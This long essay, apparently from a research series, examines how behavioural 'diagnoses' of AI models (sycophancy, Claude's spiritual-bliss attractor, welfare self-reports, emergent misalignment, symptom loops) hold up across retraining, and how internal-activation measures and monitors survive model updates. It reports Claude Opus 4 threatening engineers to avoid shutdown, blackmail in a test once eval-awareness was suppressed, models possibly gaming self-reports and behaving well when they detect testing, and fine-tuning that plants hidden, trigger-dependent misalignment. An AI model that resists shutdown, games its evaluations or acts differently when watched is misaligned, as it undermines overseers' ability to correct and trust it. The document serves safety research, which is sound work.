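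In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI promised to refine its training and system prompts to steer the model away from sycophancy. In the fuller account, it added that sycophancy tests would become part of the release process and that behavioural problems could block a launch even when other measurements looked good. These changes are sensible, but they affect what the tests can show. If a company rejects every candidate that fails a test, all the versions it releases will have passed, including some that passed by luck or because the test doesn't cover the situations in which they flatter people.

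### Claude models talking to themselves

The best-documented series of repeated tests comes from an Anthropic experiment in which two copies of a Claude model talk to each other. In the Claude 4 system card, published in May 2025, Anthropic reported that the conversations tended towards what it called a "spiritual bliss" attractor state. An attractor is a state that a system tends to settle into from many starting points. The copies discussed consciousness, thanked each other profusely, and went on to spiritual themes, emoji and a kind of meditative silence. Jake Eaton, who interviewed two Anthropic researchers for *Claude Finds God*, said it sounded a lot like Buddhism or Eastern mysticism.

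According to passages quoted in Nautilus' *Why Are These AI Chatbots Blissing Out?*, Anthropic had not intentionally trained the model to do this. The pattern also depended on the set-up from the beginning. In one variant of the experiment, the copies still discussed consciousness and expressed gratitude, but they usually ended the conversation before the spiritual stage.

For its April 2026 report on Mythos Preview, Anthropic ran 200 conversations of 30 turns with each of several models. Each conversation began with some version of an instruction that the copies could act freely. These are the results for three of the models:

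| Model | Most common subject | A common ending |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.1 | Consciousness and experience | Spiritual bliss (32% of conversations) |
| Opus 4.6 | Whether the exchange was a performance (46%) | Single emoji sent back and forth (57%) |
| Mythos Preview | Uncertainty about its own experience (50%) | Coherent but circular talk about being unable to finish (55%) |

Anthropic counted an ending as spiritual bliss if it consisted of long runs of affirmations in capital letters, infinity symbols and celebratory emoji. No model from the 4.5 generation onwards ended any of its 200 conversations that way, so the true rate for each model in this setting is probably below 1.5%.

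Whether the condition disappeared depends on how broadly one defines it. "Spiritual bliss" describes Opus 4.1 but not its successors. However, Anthropic also found that all the models lacked direction without an outside goal, and many of the newer ones still ended up in repetitive loops. An assessor who had diagnosed "falls into loops when left without a task" would have found the same condition in Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview, with different symptoms.

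Astral Codex Ten's *The Claude Bliss Attractor* explains the pattern as a slight bias that builds up through repetition. On this account, training Claude to be friendly, compassionate and curious made it somewhat like a hippie, and two hippies who talk for long enough will end up discussing consciousness. If so, a fairly small change in the model could make the pattern vanish abruptly. In an invented example where each reply is 10% more spiritual than the one before, the effect grows about 17-fold over 30 replies. If retraining reduces the bias to 5%, it grows only about fourfold.

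### One copy instead of two

*Did Claude Lose Religion, or Did Anthropic's Tests Miss It?* (Korpman, 2026) compared conversations between two copies of a model with monologues by a single copy. Opus 4.5 showed spiritual behaviour in 5% of the conversations and 98% of the monologues. Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.5 showed a similar increase from conversations to monologues. The rate in monologues was only 12.5% for Opus 4.7 and 3.5% for Opus 4.8.

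A difference between 5% and 98% can't be due to chance in any sample of reasonable size. The fall from Opus 4.7 to Opus 4.8 is also probably real. If Korpman ran 200 monologues per model, as the half-percentages suggest, the number fell from 25 monologues to 7.

However, Korpman and Anthropic seem to have counted different things. If 5% of conversations between two copies of Opus 4.5 ended in spiritual bliss as Anthropic defines it, the chance of finding none in 200 would be about 1 in 28,000. Korpman probably also counted milder spiritual talk, or used instructions that encouraged more of it. His 98% is therefore not directly comparable with the 32% for Opus 4.1.

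A monologue also needs different instructions from a conversation, and these might have prompted spiritual writing. If Opus 4.8, a later model, received the same monologue instructions and responded spiritually only 3.5% of the time, the instructions alone can't explain Opus 4.5's 98%, and Opus 4.5's weights must have made it unusually responsive to them.

Korpman's next test provides weaker evidence. He tried an escalating series of other monologue prompts, including one that offered a menu of topics, and found that these could still bring out spiritual behaviour in models that had mostly stopped showing it. Enough new prompts will eventually get a language model to produce almost any kind of text, so this result shows that the later models can still write this way, but not that they tend to.

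Other researchers had already elicited related behaviour from a model with no conversation partner. *Large Language Models Report Subjective Experience Under Self-Referential Processing* (2025) describes prompts that kept a model attending to its own processing, after which it produced structured first-person reports of experience. The effect was stronger in newer and larger models within each family, whereas the bliss pattern in Anthropic's paired conversations disappeared in the newer models. The two experiments measured different behaviour, but they show that a trend across versions in one setting may not hold in another.

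Anthropic no longer found the bliss state in the generation of models that includes Sonnet 4.5. Yet Sonnet 4.5 still reached it when Lopez-Sola, Chandaria and Laukkonen had two copies exchange 60 messages and coded the results with their own method (*Worldviews in Large Language Models*, 2026). So whether a version is found to have the symptom can depend on the choice of test, even when both tests use two copies.

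The DSM lets a clinician describe someone with alcohol use disorder as in remission "in a controlled environment", such as a locked ward without alcohol. The patient has stopped drinking, but the clinician doesn't yet know whether they will start again outside. Similarly, by early 2026, Claude's spiritual behaviour was in remission in conversations between two copies, but it took another version or two to fade from monologues.

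Anthropic also used a broader measure than the paired conversations. In its automated audits, another model puts the tested model through a wide range of scenarios, with about 2,300 investigations per model, and one score measures unprompted prayer, mantras and proclamations about the cosmos. That score was lower in Mythos Preview than in Opus 4.6. Mythos Preview came shortly before Opus 4.7, so the fall came at about the same point in the series as the one in Korpman's monologues, which supports Korpman's dating.

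Anthropic was unsure whether the fall was an improvement. It thought less spiritual behaviour was generally good, but worried that training might have suppressed something relevant to the model's welfare. Lopez-Sola and colleagues give another reason for doubt. They put harmful requests to models after various conversations, and the models responded most safely after those that had reached the bliss state. This is an effect of the context, so it is weak evidence of how the same weights would behave in a new conversation, but it makes the bliss pattern harder to call a disorder.

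### How a diagnosis can change what it describes

The philosopher Ian Hacking argued that classifying people can change them, whereas a quark behaves the same whatever physicists call it. People who receive a diagnosis may learn how such patients are supposed to behave and act differently as a result, so the description then has to change to fit them. Hacking called this the looping effect, and one of his main examples was multiple personality. As clinicians and the media described the condition more often, more patients developed it, and they had more personalities each.

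The effect can be stronger in language models because a developer can use the diagnostic criteria directly in training. If agreeing with a user's false claim is a criterion for sycophancy, the developer can generate thousands of false claims and reward the model for objecting. A psychiatrist can't keep adjusting a patient's brain until the questionnaire gives the desired result. This training works even if the model has never encountered the diagnosis, whereas the patients Hacking described usually had to hear about theirs, or at least be treated differently because of it.

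Training a model on the criteria used to diagnose it can be good treatment. For example, a model that has learned to object to false claims of every kind is less sycophantic. But the training may change only the behaviour that the criteria mention, and then the criteria no longer distinguish a healthy model from a disordered one.

Anthropic may not have done this to the bliss pattern. Its account of the series doesn't explain why the pattern disappeared, and the models' style changed a great deal at the same time. The average number of emoji per conversation fell from 1,306 with Opus 4.1 to 0.2 with Opus 4.5. Training that made Claude less effusive in general could have removed the celebratory endings even if no one was targeting them.

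Published descriptions can also affect later models by entering their training text. In one test, Claude Opus 4 threatened engineers to avoid being shut down. The Insider's *ИИ-модель Claude вела себя этично на проверках безопасности, потому что распознавала слежку* reports that Anthropic blamed science fiction about evil, self-preserving AI in the training text, and said it had not seen the behaviour again since changing its approach to training. If stories about AI can have this effect, clinical reports about AI might too. A future model could describe its training as traumatic partly because it had learned from reports of Gemini doing so.

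The businessman Aaron Levie makes a similar argument about how people treat models. Zvi Mowshowitz quotes him in *Arguments About AI Consciousness Remain Highly Motivated and At Best Overconfident* as saying that developers shouldn't want future models to learn from endless examples of people being rude to AI. Levie's argument and Anthropic's explanation are both plausible, but neither is experimental evidence. A developer could test the effect of the published case reports by training two small models on the same text, with the reports removed for one of them, and then giving both the same interview.

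### What a better score can mean

When a new version does better on a test, the symptom may have gone, the developer may have trained the model to pass that particular test, or the symptom may have moved somewhere the test doesn't look. All of these give the same result on the original test, so an assessor has to look at other results:

| Test of the new version | Symptom has gone | Trained to the test | Symptom has moved |
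|---|---|---|---|
| The published prompts | Rare | Rare | Rare |
| New prompts of the same kind | Rare | Still common | Rare |
| Other settings and related behaviour | Rare | Still common | Common in some |
| Ordinary use | Rare | Little change | Takes a different form |

Suppose a model gave in to a mistaken user in 40% of the published test conversations before retraining and 5% afterwards. The assessor also has a private set of similar conversations, in which the old version gave in 40% of the time too. If the retrained model gave in 7% of the time on the private set, that would suggest that the change is general, whereas 35% would suggest that the developer had trained it on the published set or something very like it. If the developer sees the private conversations, the assessor can use each set only once, so keeping several is useful.

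New prompts help less if the model recognises them as a test. In the study that The Insider describes, Claude Sonnet 4.5 acted as an email assistant and discovered that the executive who was about to shut it down was having an affair. It never tried blackmail, but it sometimes did when Anthropic's researchers suppressed patterns inside the model that represented "fake" and "fictional". A private set of equally artificial stories would probably have made Sonnet 4.5 look just as good as the original story did. The table therefore includes ordinary use, even though an assessor can't control it.

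Korpman's figures for Opus 4.5 fit the last column, because the model's spiritual behaviour was rare with a partner and very common in monologues. Opus 4.8 is closer to the first column, since the behaviour was rare in monologues too. The same checks would help interpret the fall in defensive answers from Opus 4 to Mythos Preview, but nobody has reported results for those answers in other settings.

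Sycophancy may have moved in a similar way. In an October 2026 post, Mowshowitz writes that Claude Opus 5.5 does not flatter in the obvious ways but consistently gives up its position when he pushes back. He thinks a test for sycophancy would miss this. Much of his evidence comes from his own use of the model, though Anthropic also found in its tests that the model tended to dismiss its own doubts and accept claims of authorisation it couldn't verify. An assessor could check for this change by comparing how often Opus 5 and Opus 5.5 abandon a correct answer after a user objects without giving a reason.

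### The dispute over Claude Opus 4.7

People have argued most about these alternatives in the case of Claude Opus 4.7. When Anthropic interviewed it, the model rated its circumstances 4.5 out of 7. Mythos Preview had given 4, and all earlier models had given less. Anthropic attributed the rise partly to Opus 4.7 placing less weight on its own welfare and more on users and safety. Anthropic said it did not know whether this was a real lack of concern, a tendency to deny having any welfare when asked, or something else.

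Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Opus 4.7 Part 3*, takes the less favourable view. The rating had gone up, but the internal patterns that Anthropic uses to track emotion were about as positive as in Mythos Preview. In interviews, Opus 4.7 said it was worried that it might have been trained to give positive reports. Mowshowitz concludes that the model seems to have "learned to give approved answers on self-reports". He doesn't think Anthropic did this on purpose, and he says that nobody knows what mainly happened.

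He quotes Janus, another critic of Anthropic's welfare work, who compares the model to a child who dislikes school. The school starts surveying its pupils' mental health and intervening when the answers are bad. The child learns to smile and give the answers the school wants, and after that it isn't safe even to look bored in class. This is a small-scale looping effect, but it depends on the child working out what the school wants. Training could produce the same answers in a model by rewarding them, without any such reasoning.

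The unchanged internal patterns are weaker evidence than they appear. Anthropic's Mythos Preview report warns that its measurements of emotion apply to any character in the text, including the user, and mostly reflect the current passage rather than a lasting state. These measurements could stay level while something more lasting improved. A half-point difference on a seven-point scale could also come from a change in how the model interprets the question. If Opus 4.7 answers "How do you feel about your situation?" by considering whether users are safe, its rating measures something different from an earlier model's, and the two are not comparable.

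Later versions have not settled the matter. Mowshowitz writes in *Opus 4.8 Part 2* that Anthropic clearly tried to correct some of these problems in Opus 4.8, and that users then reported a model that was less curious, less confident and sometimes harsh on itself. Opus 5, released in July 2026, had self-ratings among the highest of any model Anthropic had tested, but the emotion it expressed in training and ordinary use was similar to that of earlier models. In *Claude Opus 5*, Mowshowitz thought the model was mainly "the best test taker".

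The clearest figures are for Opus 5.5, whose attitude in interviews was the most positive so far. Yet it expressed positive emotion in only 17% of the conversations Mowshowitz cites from Claude's public app, compared with 26% for Opus 5. In Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, it did so in 4%, compared with 7% for Mythos 5.1. If the higher interview scores reflected a general improvement, one would expect positive emotion in ordinary use to rise too, or at least not to fall. But users may have brought different tasks to the new model, and a model that chats less while it works would also express less emotion. A fairer comparison would give the old and new models the same sample of real requests.

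The models' doubts about their own self-reports don't resolve the dispute either. Opus 5 raised such doubts in 97% of cases, according to Mowshowitz. Mythos 5.1 objected to a passage in the draft of its welfare assessment where Anthropic had written that a model's concern about shaped self-reports is not evidence that anyone shaped them. Such a concern is evidence only if a model is more likely to raise it when training has distorted its reports than when it hasn't. Critics have published the same concern many times, so a later model could have learned it from them.

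Anthropic has some evidence that would be more useful, because it can question a model repeatedly during training. Early in the training of Opus 5.5, 40% of its answers weakly supported giving it a persistent memory. By the end, almost none supported this for the model's own sake, though the model still supported memory that users control. Anthropic might find the cause by comparing the training data from before and after the change. Outsiders see only the finished version and can't tell whether such a preference faded gradually or disappeared in a single step.

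### The same case or a relative

For a diagnosis of the weights, two versions are the same case only if they have the same weights. Model names don't reliably show whether they do. GPT-4o had two sets of weights within a week, while Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 are the same underlying model. Mowshowitz explains in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* that Mythos differs only in having more permissive safeguards, mainly for biology and cybersecurity. If an assessor finds that Fable 5.2 gives in to mistaken users, Mythos 5.2 should do so too under the same instructions. For a diagnosis of the product, they are separate cases because the safeguards are part of what users encounter.

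Outside assessors, as with the psychiatrist's interviews, may test an earlier version of a model than the one people use. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, tested an early version of the model behind Mythos 5.2, and that version was better at AI research than the one Anthropic released.

Versions that share a pretrained ancestor are better thought of as relatives. Lopez-Sola and colleagues compared the pretrained Llama 3.1 70B with the assistant Meta trained from it. Both answered an 18-item questionnaire about whether the world is good, safe, enticing and alive. The assistant rated the world clearly lower on being good, safe and alive, and about the same on being enticing. They conclude that post-training made the model's outlook bleaker. But the pretrained model may have scored within the human range mainly because it predicts how people fill in questionnaires, so the study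 may be comparing an assistant's answers with an imitation of the public's. Either way, post-training changed most of the profile.

Models can also be related without a common ancestor. Anthropic trained Mythos Preview partly on text that other models had generated, and training on such text might pass on habits from models with quite different weights. Family studies helped Robins and Guze validate psychiatric diagnoses because researchers knew who was related to whom, but often only the developer of a commercial model knows which other models it is related to.

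A diagnosis of one version still provides some information about its relatives. One simple way to use it is to treat the old result as though it were a small number of runs on the new version:

estimated rate = (m × old rate + times seen in the new version) / (m + number of new runs)

Here m is the number of new runs that the old result counts as. If the old rate was 32%, as for spiritual bliss in Opus 4.1, an assessor might set m at 10 because the developer has retrained the model extensively. If the behaviour doesn't appear in 20 runs of the new version, the estimate is then 3.2 / 30, or about 11%. After 200 runs without it, the estimate is 3.2 / 210, or about 1.5%, and the old diagnosis hardly matters. If the developer had only lightly adjusted the weights, the assessor might set m at 100, and 20 runs without the behaviour would reduce the estimate only to 27%.

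Choosing m is difficult. Psychiatrists can say how often a first diagnosis of schizophrenia lasts because they have followed thousands of patients. Too few behaviours have been tracked across the different kinds of retraining to give a comparable figure for models, and the existing results are inconsistent. Spiritual behaviour in monologues carried over from Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6, then mostly disappeared in Opus 4.7. Until developers publish more series like this, m should be small after any new round of post-training. The old diagnosis is then most useful for deciding what to test first, starting with the settings where the symptom was last common.

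## Looking for a cause inside the model

An assessor who has only a model's behaviour to go on must count symptoms almost from scratch after each retraining. Assessors could instead define a condition by its cause inside the model. Down's syndrome, for example, is defined by an extra chromosome, so patients with and without a heart defect can have the same diagnosis. If sycophancy had a cause like that, an assessor could look for that cause in each new version of the model, even after the developer had trained away the most obvious flattery.

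Psychiatry has long had the same hope of finding underlying causes. Around 2010, the US National Institute of Mental Health began the Research Domain Criteria, a framework for studying dimensions such as responses to threat and reward at every level from genes to behaviour, instead of starting from DSM diagnoses. The framework has guided much research, but clinicians still diagnose depression and schizophrenia from symptoms and history, and no brain scan or blood test can confirm either. Two of its leaders, Insel and Cuthbert, argued in 2015 that mental disorders are disorders of the brain. Borsboom, Cramer and Kalis answered in 2019 that there may often be no underlying fault to find, because the symptoms sustain one another. Researchers have since looked for both kinds of cause in language models, whose internal numbers they can read and change.

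### How to find a direction for a trait

As a language model processes a token, each layer produces a list of thousands of numbers, the model's activity at that layer. An internal direction is a pattern in this activity that tracks a trait. Chen and colleagues showed in *Persona Vectors* (2025) how to find one from only a written description of the trait. Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues use a slightly modified version of the method in *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026).

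To find a direction for sycophancy, they give a model 20 prompts, each with five wordings of an instruction to be sycophantic, and do the same with instructions to be the opposite. Another model scores every answer for the trait and for coherence, and they discard the answers that fail on either. They then average the activity at one layer over each remaining answer and subtract one group's average from the other's:

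v = average activity when showing the trait − average activity when lacking it

An assessor can measure the trait in a new reply by projecting the reply's activity h onto this direction, which gives the score h·v / ‖v‖. Suppose a layer's activity had only two numbers and v was (3, 4), which has length 5. A reply with activity (2, 1) would score (6 + 4) / 5 = 2, and one with activity (4, 5) would score (12 + 20) / 5 = 6.4, so the second would be more sycophantic on this measure.

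To change the trait, the experimenter adds some of the direction to the activity while the model writes:

h ← h + c × μ × v / ‖v‖

Here μ is the usual size of the activity at that layer, and c sets the strength. A positive c strengthens the trait and a negative one weakens it. The Assistant Axis is a similar kind of direction, built from whole characters instead of a single trait. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes other work that applied the method to personality itself and extracted ten directions, one for each end of each Big Five dimension.

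Chen and colleagues also used directions to study fine-tuning, which is further training on a relatively small set of examples. According to *Knowingly Wrong* (2026), they found a strong correlation between how far fine-tuning moved a model along a direction and how strongly the model then expressed the corresponding trait. They proposed checking training data against the directions before fine-tuning to flag datasets likely to cause an unwanted change. The correlation is more promising for diagnosis than a questionnaire score because it links an internal measurement to a change in the weights, and so to a lasting state.

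However, a direction includes everything that differs between the two sets of answers. If a model told to flatter also writes longer and more excited sentences, length and excitement become part of the "sycophancy" direction. Schulz and Scheuber raise a related problem. Adding a direction bypasses the text the model reads, but researchers usually compute the direction from text that describes or shows the trait, so it may encode a character the model knows from its training text, such as a stock flatterer.

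### Emergent misalignment

The best candidate so far for an AI syndrome with a single internal cause came from Betley and colleagues (2025), who fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 programming tasks in which the assistant supplied insecure code without saying that it was insecure. The model then praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice in response to questions unrelated to programming. Betley and colleagues called this emergent misalignment, where misalignment means behaviour that conflicts with what developers or users intend. These varied symptoms appear together after one known cause and form a lasting state.

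A control experiment suggested that the code itself was not to blame. As Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, recounts, the broad misbehaviour largely disappeared when Betley and colleagues presented the same insecure code as material for a security course. Other researchers have produced the syndrome with bad advice, including Haseeb and Tahir (2026), in *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, and Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*. The rates vary widely:

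| Model | Fine-tuned on | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (Betley and colleagues) | Insecure code | 20% on 8 selected questions, 6% on a set of 48 |
| Qwen2.5 14B (Nadaf) | Insecure code | 1.8% to 5.2% |
| Qwen2.5 14B (Nadaf) | The same kind of code, presented as teaching material | 4.5% to 8.0% |
| Qwen2.5 3B (Haseeb and Tahir) | Bad medical advice | 26.8% |
| Qwen2.5 3B (Haseeb and Tahir) | Risky financial advice | 34.5% |
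| Qwen2.5 3B (Haseeb and Tahir) | Dangerous sports advice | 27.3% |
| Olmo 3.1 32B (Li and colleagues) | Bad medical advice | 4.5% |

Most of these studies used different questions, judges or cut-offs, so the table can't be used to rank the models. The two middle rows for code are comparable, though, and in them the teaching material did slightly more harm than the plain insecure code. Whatever made the difference in GPT-4o had no visible effect on this smaller model's answers.

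In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI looked for the cause inside GPT-4o. They used a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that breaks a model's activity down into many features, few of which are active at once. They compared how active 2.1 million features were before and after fine-tuning on bad advice, and selected about 1,000, mostly ones that had become more active. They then added each one to the original model's activity to see which produced misaligned answers.

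Ten features had the strongest effect. The most powerful, which Wang and colleagues named the "toxic persona" feature, is most active on quotations from morally dubious characters. Adding it made the original GPT-4o misbehave, and subtracting it made the fine-tuned models behave better. The change in this feature alone also separated every misaligned model in the comparison from every aligned one. Several of the other nine involved sarcasm.

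*Where is the Mind?* (2026) suggests that such directions give access to large repertoires of behaviour already in the weights. On this view, GPT-4o had already learned to represent many wicked characters from its pretraining text, and training on 6,000 pieces of bad code made it more like them because that was an easy way to predict the code.

Nadaf tested this idea on Qwen2.5 14B before any harmful fine-tuning. He gave the model the same answers twice, first describing the speaker as reckless and then as cautious. Because the answers were identical, the difference in the model's activity came from the description of the speaker. The patterns of difference for four unrelated subjects, including code, overlapped by 0.51 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.0008 for random patterns.

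Nadaf then removed the shared pattern from the model's activity throughout fine-tuning, and misaligned answers fell from 27.7% to zero. Removing a random pattern of the same size changed nothing. Adding the shared pattern to the untouched model produced up to 45.4% misaligned answers. These are strong results, but removing the pattern also stopped the model from learning the narrow bad behaviour it was being trained on, so the experiment doesn't show that one can block the syndrome alone. It also used only one model.

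Haseeb and Tahir looked for the parts of a model that produce the effect. They fine-tuned three copies of Qwen2.5 3B, one each on financial, sports and medical advice, and identified the five attention heads (components that move information between tokens) most involved in each copy. Three of these heads were the same in all three copies. When they replaced the output of each copy's five heads with the original model's, misaligned answers fell from 50.7% to 12.5% in the financial copy and from 41.7% to 11.1% in the sports copy, but only from 38.9% to 22.9% in the medical copy. A good part of the cause must lie outside those heads, at least in the medical copy.

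### One syndrome or several

If a single cause produced emergent misalignment, a direction taken from one misaligned model should treat another. Li and colleagues tried this with copies of Olmo 3.1 32B. They also compared the directions by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two directions are the same and 0 when they are unrelated. The direction from the copy trained on medical advice had a similarity of 0.77 with the direction from the copy trained on financial advice, and −0.04 with the direction from the copy trained on insecure code.

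They then tried to treat the medical copy, which gave misaligned answers 4.48% of the time. Removing its own direction reduced the rate to 1.30%, but removing the insecure-code copy's direction from it instead raised the rate to 15.28%.

The format of the training data may explain much of the difference. Li and colleagues rewrote bad advice as code with the same content, and found that the code format produced about half as much misalignment on average. They also found that a fine-tuned model misbehaved most on questions that the original model had represented as close to the training data (the correlation between distance and misbehaviour averaged −0.73). When they simply told a model to be evil, its misbehaviour did not follow this pattern. They conclude that emergent misalignment is ordinary generalisation from training data, not the adoption of an evil persona. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*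 (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) likewise reports that a model's activity before fine-tuning partly predicted which questions it would answer badly afterwards.

But Wang and colleagues found the toxic persona feature active in all their misaligned versions of GPT-4o, including those trained on code. The disagreement may come from the models or the methods, since a direction taken from whole answers will also contain differences in style and format. Even in GPT-4o, the symptoms depended on the training. Copies trained on code more often mentioned a desire for control, while copies trained on advice more often gave users harmful advice. Adding the toxic persona feature made the model recommend illegal acts more often but did not increase its factual errors. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) reports rates of 17% to 35% in four models. In all four,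 features for sarcasm, manipulation and role-play strengthened, while those for refusal, empathetic language and the assistant's identity weakened. Emergent misalignment looks more like a family of related conditions than like Down's syndrome.

### Whether retraining removes the cause

Wang and colleagues reversed the misalignment in GPT-4o with little retraining. After about 120 examples of secure code, 0.1% of answers were misaligned, a single ambiguous case. A similar amount of correct health advice brought the rate down to 0.5%. But the copy retrained on health advice still wrote more insecure code than the one retrained on secure code, and some other misaligned behaviours had not quite returned to normal after further training.

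Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on insecure code and then on up to 10,000 examples of helpful, harmless conversation. The models could then pass the standard questions and still give misaligned answers when a prompt contained cues related to code, such as a request to write the answer as a Python string. The retraining had made the misalignment depend on context without removing it.

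Mixing harmless conversation into the original training data had the same result. When 90% of the data was insecure code, GPT-4o was misaligned in less than 0.4% of its answers to the standard questions, but in 25.0% when the Python instruction was added. The figures for GPT-4.1 were at most 2.1% and 43.3%. In another experiment, a fifth of the training data were fish recipes with a poisonous ingredient, and the rest were safe recipes without fish. After this training, none of GPT-4o's answers to a user bored on a road trip were misaligned, but 8.7% of its answers to a user bored on a fishing trip were.

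An internal measure might detect misalignment that the standard questions miss. Wang and colleagues found that the toxic persona feature became more active when only 5% of the training data was bad, although the model still scored zero for misalignment. They regarded the increase as an early warning. Dubiński and colleagues found that models trained on 5% insecure code were already misaligned when a prompt resembled the training data. These were different training runs, so nobody has shown that the feature was detecting this hidden misalignment. A simple test would be to give the Python instruction to the models in which the feature became more active.

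Changing the weights directly has not worked better. Nadaf tried three ways of editing the shared pattern out of a model after fine-tuning, and the disposition survived all of them. In the clearest case, about 97% of the pattern formed again in the part of the model the edit had cleared. An assessor who found the pattern gone from the edited weights would have declared the model cured too early.

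### Symptoms that keep one another going

Borsboom's network theory offers a different kind of internal cause. In this theory, a disorder is a loop of symptoms that cause one another. Guilt may lead to low mood, low mood to hopelessness, and hopelessness to more guilt, so the symptoms can persist after whatever started them has gone. Lee, Hwang and colleagues, including Borsboom, looked for such loops in 12 open models in *Emergence of Psychopathological Computations in Large Language Models* (2025).

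The researchers chose six symptoms of depression and six opposite symptoms of mania, such as guilt and lack of remorse, or low self-esteem and grandiosity. They trained a sparse autoencoder on labelled sentences so that a separate feature would track each symptom. Then they had the model answer 30 questions about these symptoms 50 times. When answering each question, the model could see its previous answers to the other 29 but not to that one. The researchers artificially strengthened one symptom for the first 25 rounds and did not intervene in the last 25.

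Strengthening one symptom of depression raised the others, and many stayed high after the researchers stopped. Symptoms of mania reinforced one another in the same way, but links between depressive and manic symptoms were weaker or negative. The effects were stronger in larger models. In simulated social encounters and games, strengthening a symptom also changed the model's decisions. A model with more negativity bias, for instance, helped less and deceived more.

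Lee and colleagues also tested whether the state is hard to correct. They wrote prompts that activated either one symptom or several, then told the model to answer normally. The instruction had less effect when several symptoms were active, even after the researchers controlled for how strongly each was active.

The persistence is less impressive than it sounds, because in round 26 the model's context still contained 29 gloomy answers from round 25, even though the direct influence had ended. A model that keeps its answers consistent with earlier ones will go on being gloomy. Since the text of the conversation sustains the state, it would disappear on a fresh start. Such an in-context state could still matter to someone in a long conversation with the model.

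Lee and colleagues consider the objection that the model is only keeping its text coherent. They reply that a prompt with several symptoms is less coherent than one with a single symptom, so coherence should have made the single symptom harder to correct. The single symptom was harder to correct in most of their models with fewer than 4 billion weights. But several symptoms of depression together make a very recognisable character, perhaps a more coherent one than a person who feels guilty and is otherwise fine. Lee and colleagues accept that they have not cleanly ruled out every alternative.

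The two clusters have a similar problem. Lee and colleagues chose depression and mania partly because psychiatrists already know how their symptoms group together, which helped them check their method, but the models' training text contains the same knowledge. Some of the features may also overlap. If the direction for guilt is close to the direction for low mood, adding one will raise the reading for the other even if neither causes the other.

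### Telling rival explanations apart

Research on learned helplessness shows why finding a cause can require evidence beyond behaviour. Seligman and Maier gave dogs electric shocks they could not control, and the dogs later failed to escape shocks they could have ended. The usual explanation was that the dogs had learned their actions made no difference. But passivity might be the default response to prolonged shock, and animals overcome it only if they discover that they have control. Schulz and Scheuber point out that both theories predicted the same behaviour in every shock experiment, so decades of these experiments could not show which was right.

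Amat and colleagues found an intervention that could distinguish learned helplessness from default passivity. They let rats end their shocks by turning a wheel while silencing the ventral medial prefrontal cortex, a region at the front of the brain. If helplessness is learned, these rats had not learned it and should have been fine later. If passivity is the default and this region suppresses it, silencing the region should have removed the protection. The rats still learned to turn the wheel, but a day later they were as passive in a new task as rats that had never had control. Maier and Seligman concluded from this and later work that passivity is the default.

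Schulz and Scheuber's correspondence criterion applies to claims that a machine's state matches a human process. To meet it, a researcher must name one theory of the process and its rivals, then find an intervention for which the theories predict different results. At least one of those results must be something other language models could not forecast from text. Of the 43 studies in their audit, three compared a named theory with rivals, and none was conclusive.

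One proposed experiment looks for the cause of compulsive behaviour. An AI agent learns to perform an action for a reward, the reward then becomes worthless, and the agent keeps performing the action. It may have an inaccurate record of which actions earn which rewards, or it may have formed a habit so strong that the outcome no longer affects what it does. Silencing the pathway that links a cue directly to the action should stop the behaviour only if habit is the cause. The test works only if researchers can locate the agent's habits and goals separately.

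Lee and colleagues could use the same approach to test their loops. A rival theory is that strengthening guilt makes the model play a depressed character, which then produces all the other symptoms. To distinguish between these explanations, a researcher could strengthen guilt while suppressing low mood. Hopelessness should still rise if the character produces it, but not if guilt causes it through low mood.

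Nadaf did something close to this for emergent misalignment. One theory is that the model treats bad data as evidence about the kind of author who would write it, and becomes more like that author everywhere. A rival theory is that broad misbehaviour is an accidental by-product of training on a narrow task. Nadaf found that spreading the same amount of bad data over four subjects produced more misalignment. This favours the first theory, because spreading the data should strengthen the evidence about the author but dilute an accidental by-product. Other results were less favourable. The strongest version of the first theory predicts that a model can change along the shared pattern with almost no harm to its other predictions, but Nadaf found that such changes did unusually large harm. The first training step on ordinary, harmless conversation also pushed the model towards misaligned answers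 at least as directly as the first step on insecure code.

### Whether the measure survives retraining

Most of these experiments measured a model soon after brief fine-tuning. To follow a condition through several versions, an assessor needs to know whether a direction found in an old version still measures the same thing in a new one.

Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, tested whether detectors trained on a model's internal activity still work after the model is updated. Duan trained simple detectors on the original versions of Gemma 2 2B and Qwen2.5 7B, then applied them unchanged to the updated versions. Duan measured accuracy by AUC, the chance that a detector scores a random positive example higher than a random negative one. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect detector has an AUC of 1. Duan counted a drop in AUC of at least 0.05 as large and an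 AUC below 0.70 as a failure.

| Update | Median change in AUC | Tests with a large fall | Failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Storing the weights or activity less precisely | −0.002 to −0.006 | 0.8% to 3.3% | None |
| Fine-tuning with a small add-on to the weights | −0.037 | 43.3% | 13.8% |
| The same, with the add-on merged into the weights | −0.038 | 43.2% | 13.8% |
| Fine-tuning a model with less precise weights | −0.057 | 53.8% | 13.8% |

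Across all updates, the performance of detectors of private information fell sharply in 57% of tests, compared with 8% for detectors related to refusing requests. None of the four detectors measured a personality trait, so the figures for sycophancy or anxiety could be better or worse. A developer's full post-training also changes a model much more than these add-ons do.

New detectors trained on the updated models recovered most of the lost accuracy, so the information was usually still there and fine-tuning had mainly moved the pattern. Duan could also correct for the movement without new labelled examples, by realigning the updated model's activity with the original's. In a follow-up test, this repaired all 111 damaged detectors.

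A good AUC is not enough for a diagnosis with a cut-off, however, because AUC depends only on the order of the scores. Suppose healthy replies score about 2 in the old version and sycophantic ones about 6, with a cut-off of 4. If retraining adds 3 to every score, the detector still scores every sycophantic reply above every healthy one, but all the replies are now above the cut-off. A shift in the intercept causes the same problem for questionnaires, so measures taken inside the model need measurement invariance too.

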